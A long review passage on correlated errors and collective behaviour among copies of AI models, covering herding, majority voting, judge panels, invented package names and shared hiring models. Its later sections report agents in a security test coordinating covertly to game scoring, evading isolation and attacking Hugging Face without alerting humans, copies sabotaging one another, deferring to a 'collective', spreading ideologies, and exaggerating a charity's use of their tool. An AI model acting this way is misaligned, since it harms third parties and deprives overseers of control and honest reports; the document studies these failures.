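In nearly two-thirds of decisions, the models' written reasons show that they calculated the asset's value from their own signal alone, as 70 or 30, and left out what the earlier trades revealed. A model that does this sells at a price of 84.5 even on a good signal, because it values the asset at only 70. So the models avoided herding mainly because they overlooked useful evidence, which is less reassuring than if they had avoided it through good judgement.

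The behavior was also easy to change. Models told in the prompt that following the crowd was the best choice often did so. In the market with weak price changes, they followed the crowd in 47% of decisions, and their average profit rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the laboratory's currency. A trading firm that tuned its agents for profit could therefore end up with agents that herd.

### Reasons for the conflict

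The two experiments had no models in common, so differences between models could explain part of the conflict. But the tasks also differed in important ways.

| | Songs (Hashemi and colleagues) | Trades (Hansen and Lee) |
|---|---|---|
| An agent's own evidence | A title, then the lyrics | A signal with a stated accuracy of 70% |
| Evidence about others | Counts from up to 719 agents | A list of at most seven trades |
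| Objectively right answer | None | Yes |
| Cost of following others | None | Depends on the price |
| Result measured | Popularity in the whole group | Each agent's decision |

Price can't fully explain why the models followed their own signals, because they still did so in Hansen and Lee's third market, where the price never moved. It may still contribute in other markets, since prices usually rise when everybody wants the same thing.

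The stated accuracy of the signal probably matters more. It gave the trading agents an easy calculation, and their written reasons show that most of them did it and stopped there. An agent that faces 48 unfamiliar titles has nothing to calculate, so its best available evidence is the count of earlier recommendations, since other agents have at least read the lyrics. Agents could open only four titles, which made this worse because they couldn't recommend a song they hadn't opened. When Hashemi and colleagues let agents open 12 titles, the effects shrank but did not disappear.

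The two studies also measured different things. If a visible lead makes each agent only slightly more likely to pick a song, the effect may be hard to see in single decisions. But it can build up over 720 turns, because each extra recommendation enlarges the lead that the next agent sees. The trading sessions ended after eight turns, although the models still didn't herd when Hansen and Lee extended them to 20.

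Hansen and Lee's result doesn't cover traders who share a signal. The computer drew each trader's signal separately, so agents that followed their own signals acted on different evidence. In a real market, many copies of one model may read the same news and reach the same view. If 100 of them follow one shared signal that is right 70% of the time, all 100 are wrong 30% of the time, yet each would still count as perfectly rational in the table. Wang analyzes this case, in which AI users base their actions on a common signal, which makes runs of identical actions more likely.

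Lee has since worked on that risk. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) argue mathematically that agents built on one model share a risk that adding more agents can't reduce, and that this risk grows if agents defer to one another. Their numbers are illustrative and do not come from real markets.

### Telling agents about the crowd

Information about other agents can help or harm an agent, depending on whether the agent learns something new about the resource from it. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) observed both effects in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*. In their experiments, 16 agents each had one job to submit to one of two servers. Server A could process six jobs per round and server B two, so a perfect split would finish all the jobs in two rounds.

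When GPT-6 Luna agents could see how many requests each server had received, all 16 went to server A. The ten that A rejected then saw that server B had been idle and went there, but B could take only two. The other eight returned to A. This happened in all 12 groups. When agents couldn't see the counts, those that were rejected mostly tried A again, and the jobs finished sooner.

The same counts helped when server A had failed and recovered but an out-of-date status report still listed it as down. Under one set of instructions, Claude Haiku 5.5 agents missed 74% of their deadlines without the counts and about 20% with them, because one successful request showed that A was working again.

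Even news that a server had recovered could draw too many agents to it. In another test, nine agents with jobs left for the final round learned that server A had recovered. In all 24 trials with Haiku in which the instructions explained how A could recover, all nine chose A. It processed six jobs and server B processed none, although together they could have processed eight. This was still better than withholding the news. An agent that foresaw the rush to A would choose B, where it would be certain to succeed, but if all nine copies foresaw the rush and reasoned alike, they would all choose B and only two jobs would get done.

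Warnings about crowds can backfire for the same reason. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) describes a route-choice experiment in which a shared warning made agents avoid a road that then stayed less crowded. People given the warning responded in more varied ways. Of 240 human participants, 129 averaged less than an hour per trip, while none of the agents did.

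### Giving each agent its own random number

Ezaki and colleagues also added a number to each prompt without saying how to use it. The agents in a group either all had the same number or each had a different one. With GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, different numbers spread the requests over both servers and more jobs finished, though the overall share of requests to each server barely changed. This matches their earlier experiment with random identifiers. They report the benefit for only these two models, so a number in the prompt may not help every agent.

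Ordinary software can make the random choice instead. If each of the nine agents had independently gone to B with a probability of one in four, they would have finished 7.4 jobs on average instead of six. Mori and Johnson recommend that a language model set the probability and a random number generator make each decision.

The probability has to be right, though. Reversing 15% of decisions at random, as in some of Mori and Johnson's runs, does little for agents that always want to go. Each still goes 85% of the time, and four of them overload two places in 89% of rounds. Lowering each agent's probability of going to 25% cuts overload to 5% of rounds, but only one agent goes on average, leaving half the capacity unused.

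Large groups can much more easily fill most of the available places without exceeding the limit. If 400 agents share 200 places and each independently goes with a probability of 45%, they fill 180 places on average and exceed the limit only about 2% of the time.

*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) studied groups of seven agents, based on small, old models such as GPT-2, that competed for a limited number of places. When there were places for fewer than about half of the agents, overload was lowest if each agent went at random with probability C/N, where C is the number of places and N is the number of agents. When places were plentiful, groups that mixed different models and learned from results did better than random choice, with almost no overload.

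Part of that advantage comes from caution. With five places for seven agents, the random agents aim to fill all five, so they overload the places 36% of the time. In one version of the learning groups, only three or four agents typically went, even when there was room for more. If seven agents each tossed a fair coin to decide, about the same number would go, and they would overload the five places only 6% of the time.

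## Copies of one language model that make the same mistakes

Copies of a language model can agree on a wrong answer without seeing one another's work. They have the same weights, so if one copy gets a question wrong, the others may too. This matters because developers often use agreement as a safety check. They ask a model the same question several times and take the most common answer, or they have one copy review what another has written.

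### A majority vote among five copies

Suppose five copies each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time, and the group adopts the majority's answer. The group errs when at least three copies are wrong. If the copies err independently, the probability is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.86%

If the copies always give the same answer, the group errs 10% of the time, exactly as often as one copy. In between, suppose they all share one answer on half of the occasions and answer independently on the other half:

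0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 0.86% = 5.4%

Adding copies hardly improves on that. With 101 copies, the independent half contributes almost no errors, but the shared half still contributes 5%.

| | Independent | Shared half the time | Identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy is wrong | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| The majority is wrong | 0.86% | 5.4% | 10% |
| All five agree | 59% | 80% | 100% |
| A unanimous answer is wrong | 1 in 59,000 | 1 in 16 | 1 in 10 |

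Copies of one model can make the same mistakes without influencing one another. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly on every run and the other 10% wrongly on every run, a majority vote among its copies is no more accurate than a single copy.

Majority voting can even lower accuracy. If a model gets a yes-or-no question right on only 40% of runs, a majority of five gets it right 32% of the time. *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026) reports that one call to a Gemini model scored 78.54 on questions about videos, while the majority of three runs scored 77.38, because two or more runs often misread a scene in the same way.

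### Repeated samples of one model

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) provides the most direct measurement of shared error among copies. They asked 15 models for rough numerical estimates on 529 questions, and collected 2.5 million answers from teams of 2 to 30 copies before the copies communicated. They measured each error in powers of ten, so an estimate of 10,000 for a true value of 100 has an error of 2.

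They split each error into the model's overall bias μ, a part that all copies share on a given question, and a part that varies from copy to copy. If A is the variance of the shared part and B the variance of the rest, the average squared error of a team of N copies is

μ² + A + B/N

Adding copies shrinks only the last term. For the typical model, A made up 90.6% of the variance, so thirty copies could remove only about 9% of the squared error even if there were no overall bias. The absolute error of teams of thirty was a median of 1.7% lower than that of a single copy. The reduction would have been 74% to 79% if the copies' answers to each question had centred on the correct one.

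Another way to express this is to count effective votes, the number of independent answers that would be worth as much as N correlated ones:

Effective votes = N / [1 + (N − 1) ρ]

Here ρ is the average correlation between two copies' errors, and the denominator is the bracketed term in the variance formula for fleets. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a paper on a mathematics competition, gives an example in which eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to 2.6 independent votes. Fortuna and Bertalanič's thirty copies were equivalent to about 1.1.

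Their models were small by current standards and ran with reasoning modes switched off. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested whether reasoning helps by switching it on and off in two Qwen3 models without changing the weights, and measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem were identical. On 500 mathematics problems, switching reasoning on raised this rate from 38% to 51% in the smaller model and from 30% to 49% in the larger one. The rate rose in all ten comparisons, across five sets of problems.

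Reasoning also made errors rarer. Problems that a model got right on fewer than half of its runs became 2.7 times less common. In the main mathematics test, the two effects roughly cancelled out, and voting achieved about a quarter of the improvement still possible with or without reasoning. A stronger model therefore leaves fewer errors for a vote to correct, but the remaining wrong answers are more likely to receive the most votes.

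Samples from one model can also agree strongly and still often be wrong. Althoubi cites a study by Ding in which GPT-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time on graduate-level science questions where its samples agreed strongly. That figure is rough because Ding did not record the exact model versions.

### Different models with similar mistakes

Agreement between different models is a separate matter, since they have different weights and often different developers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined it with three sets of data:

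| Task | Models | Size of task | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Expected from random guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 questions | 42% | 13% |
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 questions | 60% | 33% |
| Rating résumés for jobs | 20 | 1,800 pairs | – | – |

The often-quoted figure of 60% comes from the Helm questions, which offer only three wrong answers each. The résumé task had no wrong options to match, so the researchers compared how far each model's ratings differed from human ratings. Those differences were also correlated across models.

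Two models from the same developer gave the same wrong answer more often than two from different developers, by 7 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2 on Helm. Sharing a base architecture added 8 points on HuggingFace. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even with developer and architecture accounted for. Products with different names can also behave like copies. On Helm, a Google model and a Writer model gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection.

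Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, confirmed the trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions by chance, simply because both are right. The measure therefore counts only agreement beyond chance:

Similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

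The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. This similarity affects models that grade other models. One Qwen model judged that a smaller Qwen model was right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67% of the time. But on a multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model had scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

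In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. Some of the errors are debatable, because the right answer was whichever one most of 100 human readers chose, and people disagreed about many of the items.

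Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave mathematics problems to 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and found that all of them failed on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. Voting among the models cannot produce a correct answer to those problems. Chen used a common statistical model, also found in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026), in which each error combines a factor shared by all the language models with noise specific to each one. Under that model, the correlations between pairs of language models imply that all of them would fail together on only about 2% of problems. As with the 100 agents that overloaded a service, the pairwise correlation does not determine how often all of them fail together.

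Copies of one model make more similar mistakes than different models do. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's data, the errors of two copies of one model had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for two different models. Althoubi found that on multiple-choice questions with up to ten options, two wrong answers from one model matched 59% to 77% of the time. The figure for different models was 42% on Kim and colleagues' HuggingFace questions, but this is only a loose comparison because the models and questions differed.

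### When discussion produces false consensus

Discussion can make copies agree without making them more accurate. Fortuna and Bertalanič let the copies in a team see one another's estimates and revise their own. After three rounds, the spread of estimates within a team had shrunk by 93%, but their shared error had barely changed. In a second set of runs, copies that revised their answers alone did at least as well.

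Anyone who took the narrower spread as a sign of precision would have become much more confident in estimates that were hardly better. Half of the individual estimates were off by a factor of about 70 or more. The copies shared this error before they communicated, whereas the agents in the song experiment developed shared preferences by seeing one another's choices.

Different models can also all agree on a wrong answer. Kohli's nine judges all agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and were wrong on 9% of those 319. The Gradient Institute recommends treating unanimous agreement as a possible warning sign, especially in new or ambiguous situations. But a rule that flagged every unanimous answer would mostly flag correct ones. In the example where five copies share an answer half the time, 94% of unanimous answers are right.

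*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) proposes a more selective check that needs no answer key. The check gives two models a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and the check could prove that at least 11% were. It misses consistent errors, in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

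### Software packages that do not exist

Programmers use packages, which are bundles of code that anyone can download by name from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. When a language model writes code, it sometimes names a package that does not exist. The download normally fails, and the programmer looks for another package. But if an attacker has registered the invented name, the programmer's computer downloads whatever the attacker put there.

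This attack is worthwhile only if copies of the model repeatedly invent the same package name. Suppose 1,000 programmers ask copies of one model for help with the same task, and 5% of the answers include an invented package. At the same 5% error rate per copy, an attacker who registers one of the invented names reaches 50 programmers if the names are all identical, but only one if they are all different.

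In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) measured this repetition by rerunning 500 prompts that had produced invented package names, ten times each. According to the security company Socket, 43% of the names came back every time. Another 39% never returned, according to *Your AI coding assistant wrote this line*. An attacker could therefore separate the stable names from the rest by repeating the prompts.

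Different models share fewer of these names. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) reports that 81% of the invented names were each produced by only one of the 16 models it studied. Most names would therefore reach many programmers only because many of them use copies of the same model.

Churilov repeated the study in April 2026 with five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist, about the same as for the commercial models of 2024. All five models invented the same 104 names, under 5% of the 2,282 distinct invented names. Churilov ran each prompt only once per model, so these results do not show whether newer models repeat the same invented names as often as the older ones did.

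*Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested whether models would go along with false premises, such as a request to use a fictional package. Of 270 prompts, 11 fooled all 17 models, and most of the prompts that fooled nearly every model named plausible-looking packages. The user supplied those names, so the result shows that different models accept the same false names, not that they invent the same ones.

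There is less evidence of actual attacks. Within about six months, somebody had registered 25 of Churilov's 2,282 names, and at least one of the new packages contained malware. Researchers and defenders also register such names, so the other 24 were not necessarily hostile. The models also suggested at least 23 other packages that had contained malware before the registries removed them. Churilov's list of shared names was accidentally public for most of those six months. The names on it were not registered more often than the others, but the comparison was too small to detect a moderate effect.

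In an earlier test, the researcher Bar Lanyado registered a harmless package under an invented name. Willison's *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* reports that it was downloaded 30,000 times in three months. That count does not show how many downloads followed a model's suggestion, and none of these studies counts victims.

Each party also has only a small share of the responsibility, because the programmers, the model's developer and the registry are separate. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of setting as an open environment, where no central authority governs the agents and failures appear at the level of the whole population.

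### Employers and investors who rely on one model

Shared judgement can also do harm even when it is defensible. Kim and colleagues simulated employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75^20). When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all the employers used the same model, they would interview the same quarter of applicants, and the other 75% would get none.

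Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable. When each employer instead had one job to fill and moved down its list if its first choice went elsewhere, about as many people were hired whichever models the employers used. In that version, applicants were more likely to get an employer they preferred when all employers used one model, because the favourites could choose among many offers. Employers did worst when they all used one model, because they all missed the same good candidates. The ratings came from real models reading real résumés, but the labour market was simulated.

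In finance, the argument relies more on modelling. Suppose 10,000 investors hold the same fund, and each has an automated adviser that recommends selling on 5% of days. The market can absorb 1,000 sales a day. If the advisers decide independently, about 500 investors sell each day, well below the limit. If the advisers all make the same decision on half of the days, the average is still 500, but on 2.5% of days, or about six trading days a year, all 10,000 investors sell at once.

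Neither Hansen and Lee's laboratory market nor Nagaraj and Lee's mathematical argument shows how large this risk is in practice. Estimating it would require knowing how many real advisers or traders run on one model, how much money they control, and how often they give the same advice on the same day.

When copies of one language model work as financial advisers, their shared mistakes could affect prices much less than quiz results suggest. The copies serve clients with different ages, savings and instructions, and a falling price attracts buyers who use other methods. However, the copies can all react to the same announcement within seconds.

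### Ways to make errors less alike

The easiest remedies have little effect. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, changed the error of the teams in Fortuna and Bertalanič's tests by about 1% at most. It spreads the answers out, but around the same wrong value. Giving each copy a different prompt did slightly better, although the improvement could have been due to chance. *Model Capability Dominates* tested prompts that assigned different strategies to different copies, such as starting with small cases or working backwards, and found that this did not solve the problem.

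Combining different models helps more than using copies of one model. When Fortuna and Bertalanič combined five models of similar accuracy, the mixed team's error was 6.6% lower than that of teams made up of copies of just one of those models. Chen also found that a diverse group of models outperformed repeated samples from one model when quality was equal.

Choosing models from different families is less valuable than it sounds. For two models with error rates p₁ and p₂ on false claims, and a correlation ρ between their errors, Gorbett and colleagues give the probability that both accept the same false claim:

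Both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ √[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)]

If two models are each wrong 10% of the time, both are wrong together 1% of the time when their errors are independent, 3.3% when the correlation between errors is ρ = 0.26, and 4.2% when ρ = 0.36. The last two figures use the correlations measured across and within model families, respectively, with simple classifiers that read each model's verdict from its internal activity. The measured rate of false agreement fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one type of classifier and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the particular pair mattered far more than whether the two models came from the same family.

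Results on package names suggest that models from the same family also make the same mistakes. In *Names Can Hurt* (2026), when a system passed failed requests to a second model of the same family, the second model succeeded on only 16.5% of them. The paper suggests pairing models from different families as a next step but does not test this.

Running a program, looking up a law or asking a person with first-hand knowledge avoids shared mistakes by adding independent information that more copies of the same model cannot supply. The information must also be independent of anyone who might exploit the mistake. In *Names Can Hurt*, half of the package names that small models invented already existed on PyPI as low-quality or lookalike packages, so checking that a name exists would not have caught them. A company's own list of approved packages would be safer, because outsiders cannot add to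 it.

### One excellent model against several weaker ones

Replacing copies of one model with a diverse group can increase errors if the other models are worse. Suppose one model is right 97% of the time, and five others are each right 80% of the time with fully independent errors. A majority vote of the five is wrong 5.8% of the time, almost twice as often as the single model. In practice, the five models' errors would be correlated, so the gap would be wider.

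Experiments support this objection. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model reached 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote could not identify which one because, on average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. None of the 4,928 mixtures that Fortuna and Bertalanič tried on their main set of questions was significantly better than the best single-model team. In Kim and colleagues' labour market, employers did best with the latest models, even though the errors of these models were more alike than those of randomly chosen ones.

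These results compare average accuracy, which does not measure how many users are wrong at the same time. Many simultaneous errors are worse than the same number spread over time only if the damage grows faster than the number of errors, as it does when an attacker needs many victims or a market can absorb only so many sales at once.

A weaker model can also be a useful checker even if it would be a poor voter. Suppose the excellent model and another model answer the same yes-or-no questions separately, and a person reviews every disagreement. The formula gives the following results, using 0.9 as a plausible correlation for copies and 0.26 for different models.

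| Checker | Errors that the checker exposes | Answers sent for review |
|---|---|---|
| Another copy, right 97% of the time, ρ = 0.9 | 10% | 0.6% |
| A different model, right 90% of the time, ρ = 0.26 | 46% | 9.7% |
| A different model, right 90% of the time, ρ = 0 | 90% | 12.4% |

The copy misses nine in ten errors, though it looks efficient because it sends very little for review. The different model catches nearly half, but requires about seven reviews for every error found.

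## Agents that took up one another's misconduct in July 2026

Copies of a model can make the same mistake without any contact. In July 2026, however, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart during a security test found a way to exchange messages, and hundreds of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, whose platform developers use to share AI models and data.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the episode for METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and spent six days at OpenAI. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructs the episode from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents' written reasoning.

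### From a request for help to 700 attackers

In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent receives a program with a known security flaw and must use that flaw to break in. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 95% of those in the attack ran on one internal research model, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

On 8 July, an agent concluded that its task was impossible and posted a message on a service that other agents also used, asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages there. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had taken part. Most of their messages were about ways to get a passing score without solving the task as intended.

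On 11 July, the group began attacking Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked. Over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board joined the attack, and about 700 agents took part in all. They reached Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded private code before the company shut them out on 13 July. OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own agents until 20 July.

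Within hours of the first message, the agents had worked out answers that would have earned a passing score. But they had read the research paper about ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would also examine how they had found each answer. OpenAI had not set up such a grader. Because they shared this false belief, hundreds of agents worked for days to get past the supposed check and eventually attacked another company.

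### What one agent would have done alone

If every agent would have attacked Hugging Face on its own, the 700 attackers would only be repeating the same individual defect, like the Waymo cars that a fault sent into closed freeway lanes. Some evidence suggests this. OpenAI's technical report describes an agent in a May training run that needed files it could not reach and tried to get around the limits on its internet access. This was before agents began leaving one another messages. According to the report, cheating also became more common during the internal model's training, partly because it sometimes earned a reward.

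The agents on the message board were also an unusual minority. Anderson argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. OpenAI's figures support this. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer also joined the board more often.

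The 90% figure measures only how readily agents joined an attack when most of them were already cheating. Wijk and colleagues studied only agents that had reached the board, and an agent with a solvable task might have read the same messages and ignored them.

The agents' reasoning also contains evidence of influence. One agent recognised that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." But few agents gave such reasons. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the motives of 100 attackers that joined during the busiest hour, allowing more than one motive per attacker. Of these, 97 wanted information about the scoring or access to it, and 89 were looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 25 mentioned an assignment from another agent or a division of labour, and 21 wanted to help their peers.

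The agents' stated motives probably understate the group's influence. An agent that reads about a successful break-in may join to get information about the scoring, even though it would never have thought of attacking Hugging Face on its own. The classification is also uncertain because the investigators did not have time to check it carefully, and they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They noticed that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. A model may excuse misconduct by its own copies, which would make it a poor judge of their behavior.

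The group occasionally restrained an agent. One agent asked the message board whether it should email a researcher for access to a private dataset. Another objected that this would be social engineering, meaning manipulating a person, and the first agent dropped the idea. No agent tried to alert a human to the attack, and searches of all the transcripts found at most six agents that considered reporting misconduct. Some took their concerns to the message board instead.

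### What the agents gained by sharing

One agent found working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July and discovered the first way into the company's systems the next morning. A second agent gained much deeper access that afternoon. Hundreds of others used or extended these discoveries.

Suppose each of 700 agents has a 0.5% chance of finding a way in by itself. If they work separately, three or four of them get in on average. If the first to succeed tells the others, there is a 97% chance that all 700 can get in (1 − 0.995^700). A test of one agent would end without a break-in 199 times out of 200.

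Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that one agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with much more time. For example, an agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so it could never see how the answer was scored. Some agents near the end of their budgets submitted anyway so that others could learn from the result. Others risked almost certain failure at their own tasks in experiments for the group, sometimes after another agent had pressed them to keep a promise.

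The investigators caution that the agents had not found a general way to fool the scoring by 13 July, and that some of the coordination may have distracted them. OpenAI attributes the main chain of the break-in to an instance of the internal model, but its chronology also includes other agents reproducing and extending the work.

Sharing helps less when a job divides easily into separate parts. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) compared two ways of searching 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. In one, 45 agents shared a forum and chose where to look. In the other, independent agents each searched an assigned part of the code. With the model Mythos Preview, the results were:

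| | Coordinated agents | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Text processed (tokens) | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Flaws per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 |

Anthropic judged the coordinated group and the independent agents comparable, for the same amount of computation, in the parts of the code that both searched. The coordinated group looks three times as efficient overall, but about half of the flaws it found were in parts that the independent agents had not been told to search. The two methods found only 12 of the same flaws, so together they found more than either did alone.

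Sharing helps more in a break-in because each step may depend on the one before. An agent that cannot find the first step never gets to try the second, even if it would be good at it. Anderson adds that attackers who work in parallel can do more before the defenders respond.

The most direct way to measure the group's effect would be to run the test with and without a message board, keeping the model, tasks and budgets the same. Neither OpenAI nor METR reports such a comparison. The available evidence suggests that many agents would have cheated alone, but that far fewer would have attacked Hugging Face.

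### The unusual conditions of the test

To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI ran them without the classifiers that normally block dangerous cybersecurity requests. According to Anderson, it also deliberately disabled monitoring systems and used models that refused fewer such requests. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that its usual product software and instructions could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. A system that reviews risky actions would also have flagged most of the dangerous ones in the runs OpenAI tested.

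A reduction of that size would lower the risk from a group by less than it lowers the risk from a single agent. In the example above, each agent's chance of finding a way in would fall from 0.5% to 0.005%. The chance that at least one of 700 agents finds it would fall from 97% to 3.4%, about a 28-fold reduction. With 70,000 agents, that chance would be 97% again.

On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about an earlier run of the same test, and staff traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board. They decided the run did not have to stop. After an outage in early July, OpenAI replaced the service the agents had used, which erased their messages. Within a day of the restart, agents had set up a new board.

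Training may have made the agents more likely to cooperate. OpenAI trains its models to delegate work to subordinate agents through an official tool, and it believes this taught them to look for collaborators even when the tool was unavailable. During one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases became much more common.

According to Anderson, OpenAI also believes that this kind of training was an important reason agents deferred to one another. In July, one agent deciding whether to sacrifice its own task wrote, "We should obey collective". Nine of the 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues sampled at random had received assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent. A model without such training might have read the same instructions and returned to its own work.

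The behaviour is not limited to OpenAI's models. Anderson describes a report from the UK's AI Security Institute in which copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs. That incident seems to have been less serious. Anthropic probably uses similar training to OpenAI.

### Copies with conflicting instructions

The agents on the message board had different but compatible tasks. To test what happens when goals are incompatible, Anthropic told three copies of one model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. At first, none of them knew that the others existed.

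When three copies of a model shared a computer, they soon treated one another as deliberately obstructive and began to sabotage one another. This happened with every model that Anthropic tested, whereas a single copy would have had no rival. The copies shut down one another's programs and locked one another out of the computer. Some disguised their own software as another agent's.

Each model played 120 episodes of up to four hours. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce, although sometimes only after one copy had locked out the others. Most episodes with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In some of the truces, the copies apologised, removed their harmful code and asked a human to decide.

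This sabotage is a clearer fleet-scale failure than the July attack because it requires a second agent as a target. The agents need not be identical, though. The conflict comes from their instructions, so three different models with the same instructions might also sabotage one another.

### Two routes to many agents going wrong at once

Anderson distinguishes two ways misconduct can appear in many agents at nearly the same time. It can spread from one agent to another through messages or shared files. Or one feature of a shared environment, such as a passage in a company's code or on a popular web page, can affect every agent that encounters it, even if the agents never communicate.

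In July, the impossible tasks and the paper about ExploitGym affected agents individually and led many of them to look for a way to cheat. They then learned from the message board what other agents had found and were doing. Better isolation would have stopped the messages but left the impossible tasks in place. Removing those tasks would have meant fewer agents looked for help, but any that still found the board could have joined in.

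The number of agents also affects the two routes differently. If a shared passage misleads 5% of the agents that read it, that rate is the same however many agents there are, and testing agents one at a time can measure it if the test includes the passage.

For spread between agents, let k be the number of others that each misbehaving agent reaches, and q the chance that each of them copies it. The average number of new cases per case is

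R = kq

If q is 5% and each agent reaches ten others (k = 10), R is 0.5, and an outbreak involves two agents on average, including the first, before it dies out. If each agent reaches 40 others, R is 2, and the behaviour can spread through much of the fleet even though the agents are no easier to influence. On a message board that everyone reads, k grows with the number of agents, so a small trial may show only outbreaks that die out.

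Several of Anthropic's other experiments show how similarly copies behave in the same situation. When 30 agents started work on a computer game together, 18 chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop", for their branch of the code. In another, agents managing job queues for a system with limited capacity flooded it with requests. In one run, the system accepted 117 of their 2.4 million requests.

Communication can also stop agents from using information that only one of them has. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, but individual agents had other facts that should have changed the decision. After a discussion, a majority chose correctly in about 85% of episodes with Mythos 5, but in 17% to 36% with the other models. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every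 time.

### How easily bad ideas spread

In controlled experiments, harmful ideas have so far spread less readily than the July attack might suggest. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) put six agents to work on a shared coding project and gave one of them an ideology and the urge to spread it. That agent could only send messages. The researchers counted another agent as "infected" if it clearly advocated the ideology in the notes it kept for later.

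A harmless ideology, concern for the welfare of AI systems, spread among agents running on every model compared except DeepSeek V3.2, whose agents did not record it in their notes. An ideology of AI supremacy spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Ideas spread less when the first agent could reach only one other agent, which had to pass them on to the rest. Agents without a task or an identity of their own were more susceptible.

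A short warning in an agent's instructions made it almost immune. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that such ideas pose a real but currently limited risk. Their experiment used messages they had refined over many rounds to make them spread. Ordinary contact may also change agents, without messages designed to spread. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) reports that agents became more antisocial after playing competitive games with one another, especially against malicious opponents.

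False claims can also grow as agents repeat them. In *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich describes a project in which agents on different models shared a chat and other tools. The agents offered a charity a tool for checking whether people qualified for benefits, and the charity politely declined. They recorded the reply as a sign that the tool was useful, and by the end of the campaign they were telling other people that the charity was using it to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries.

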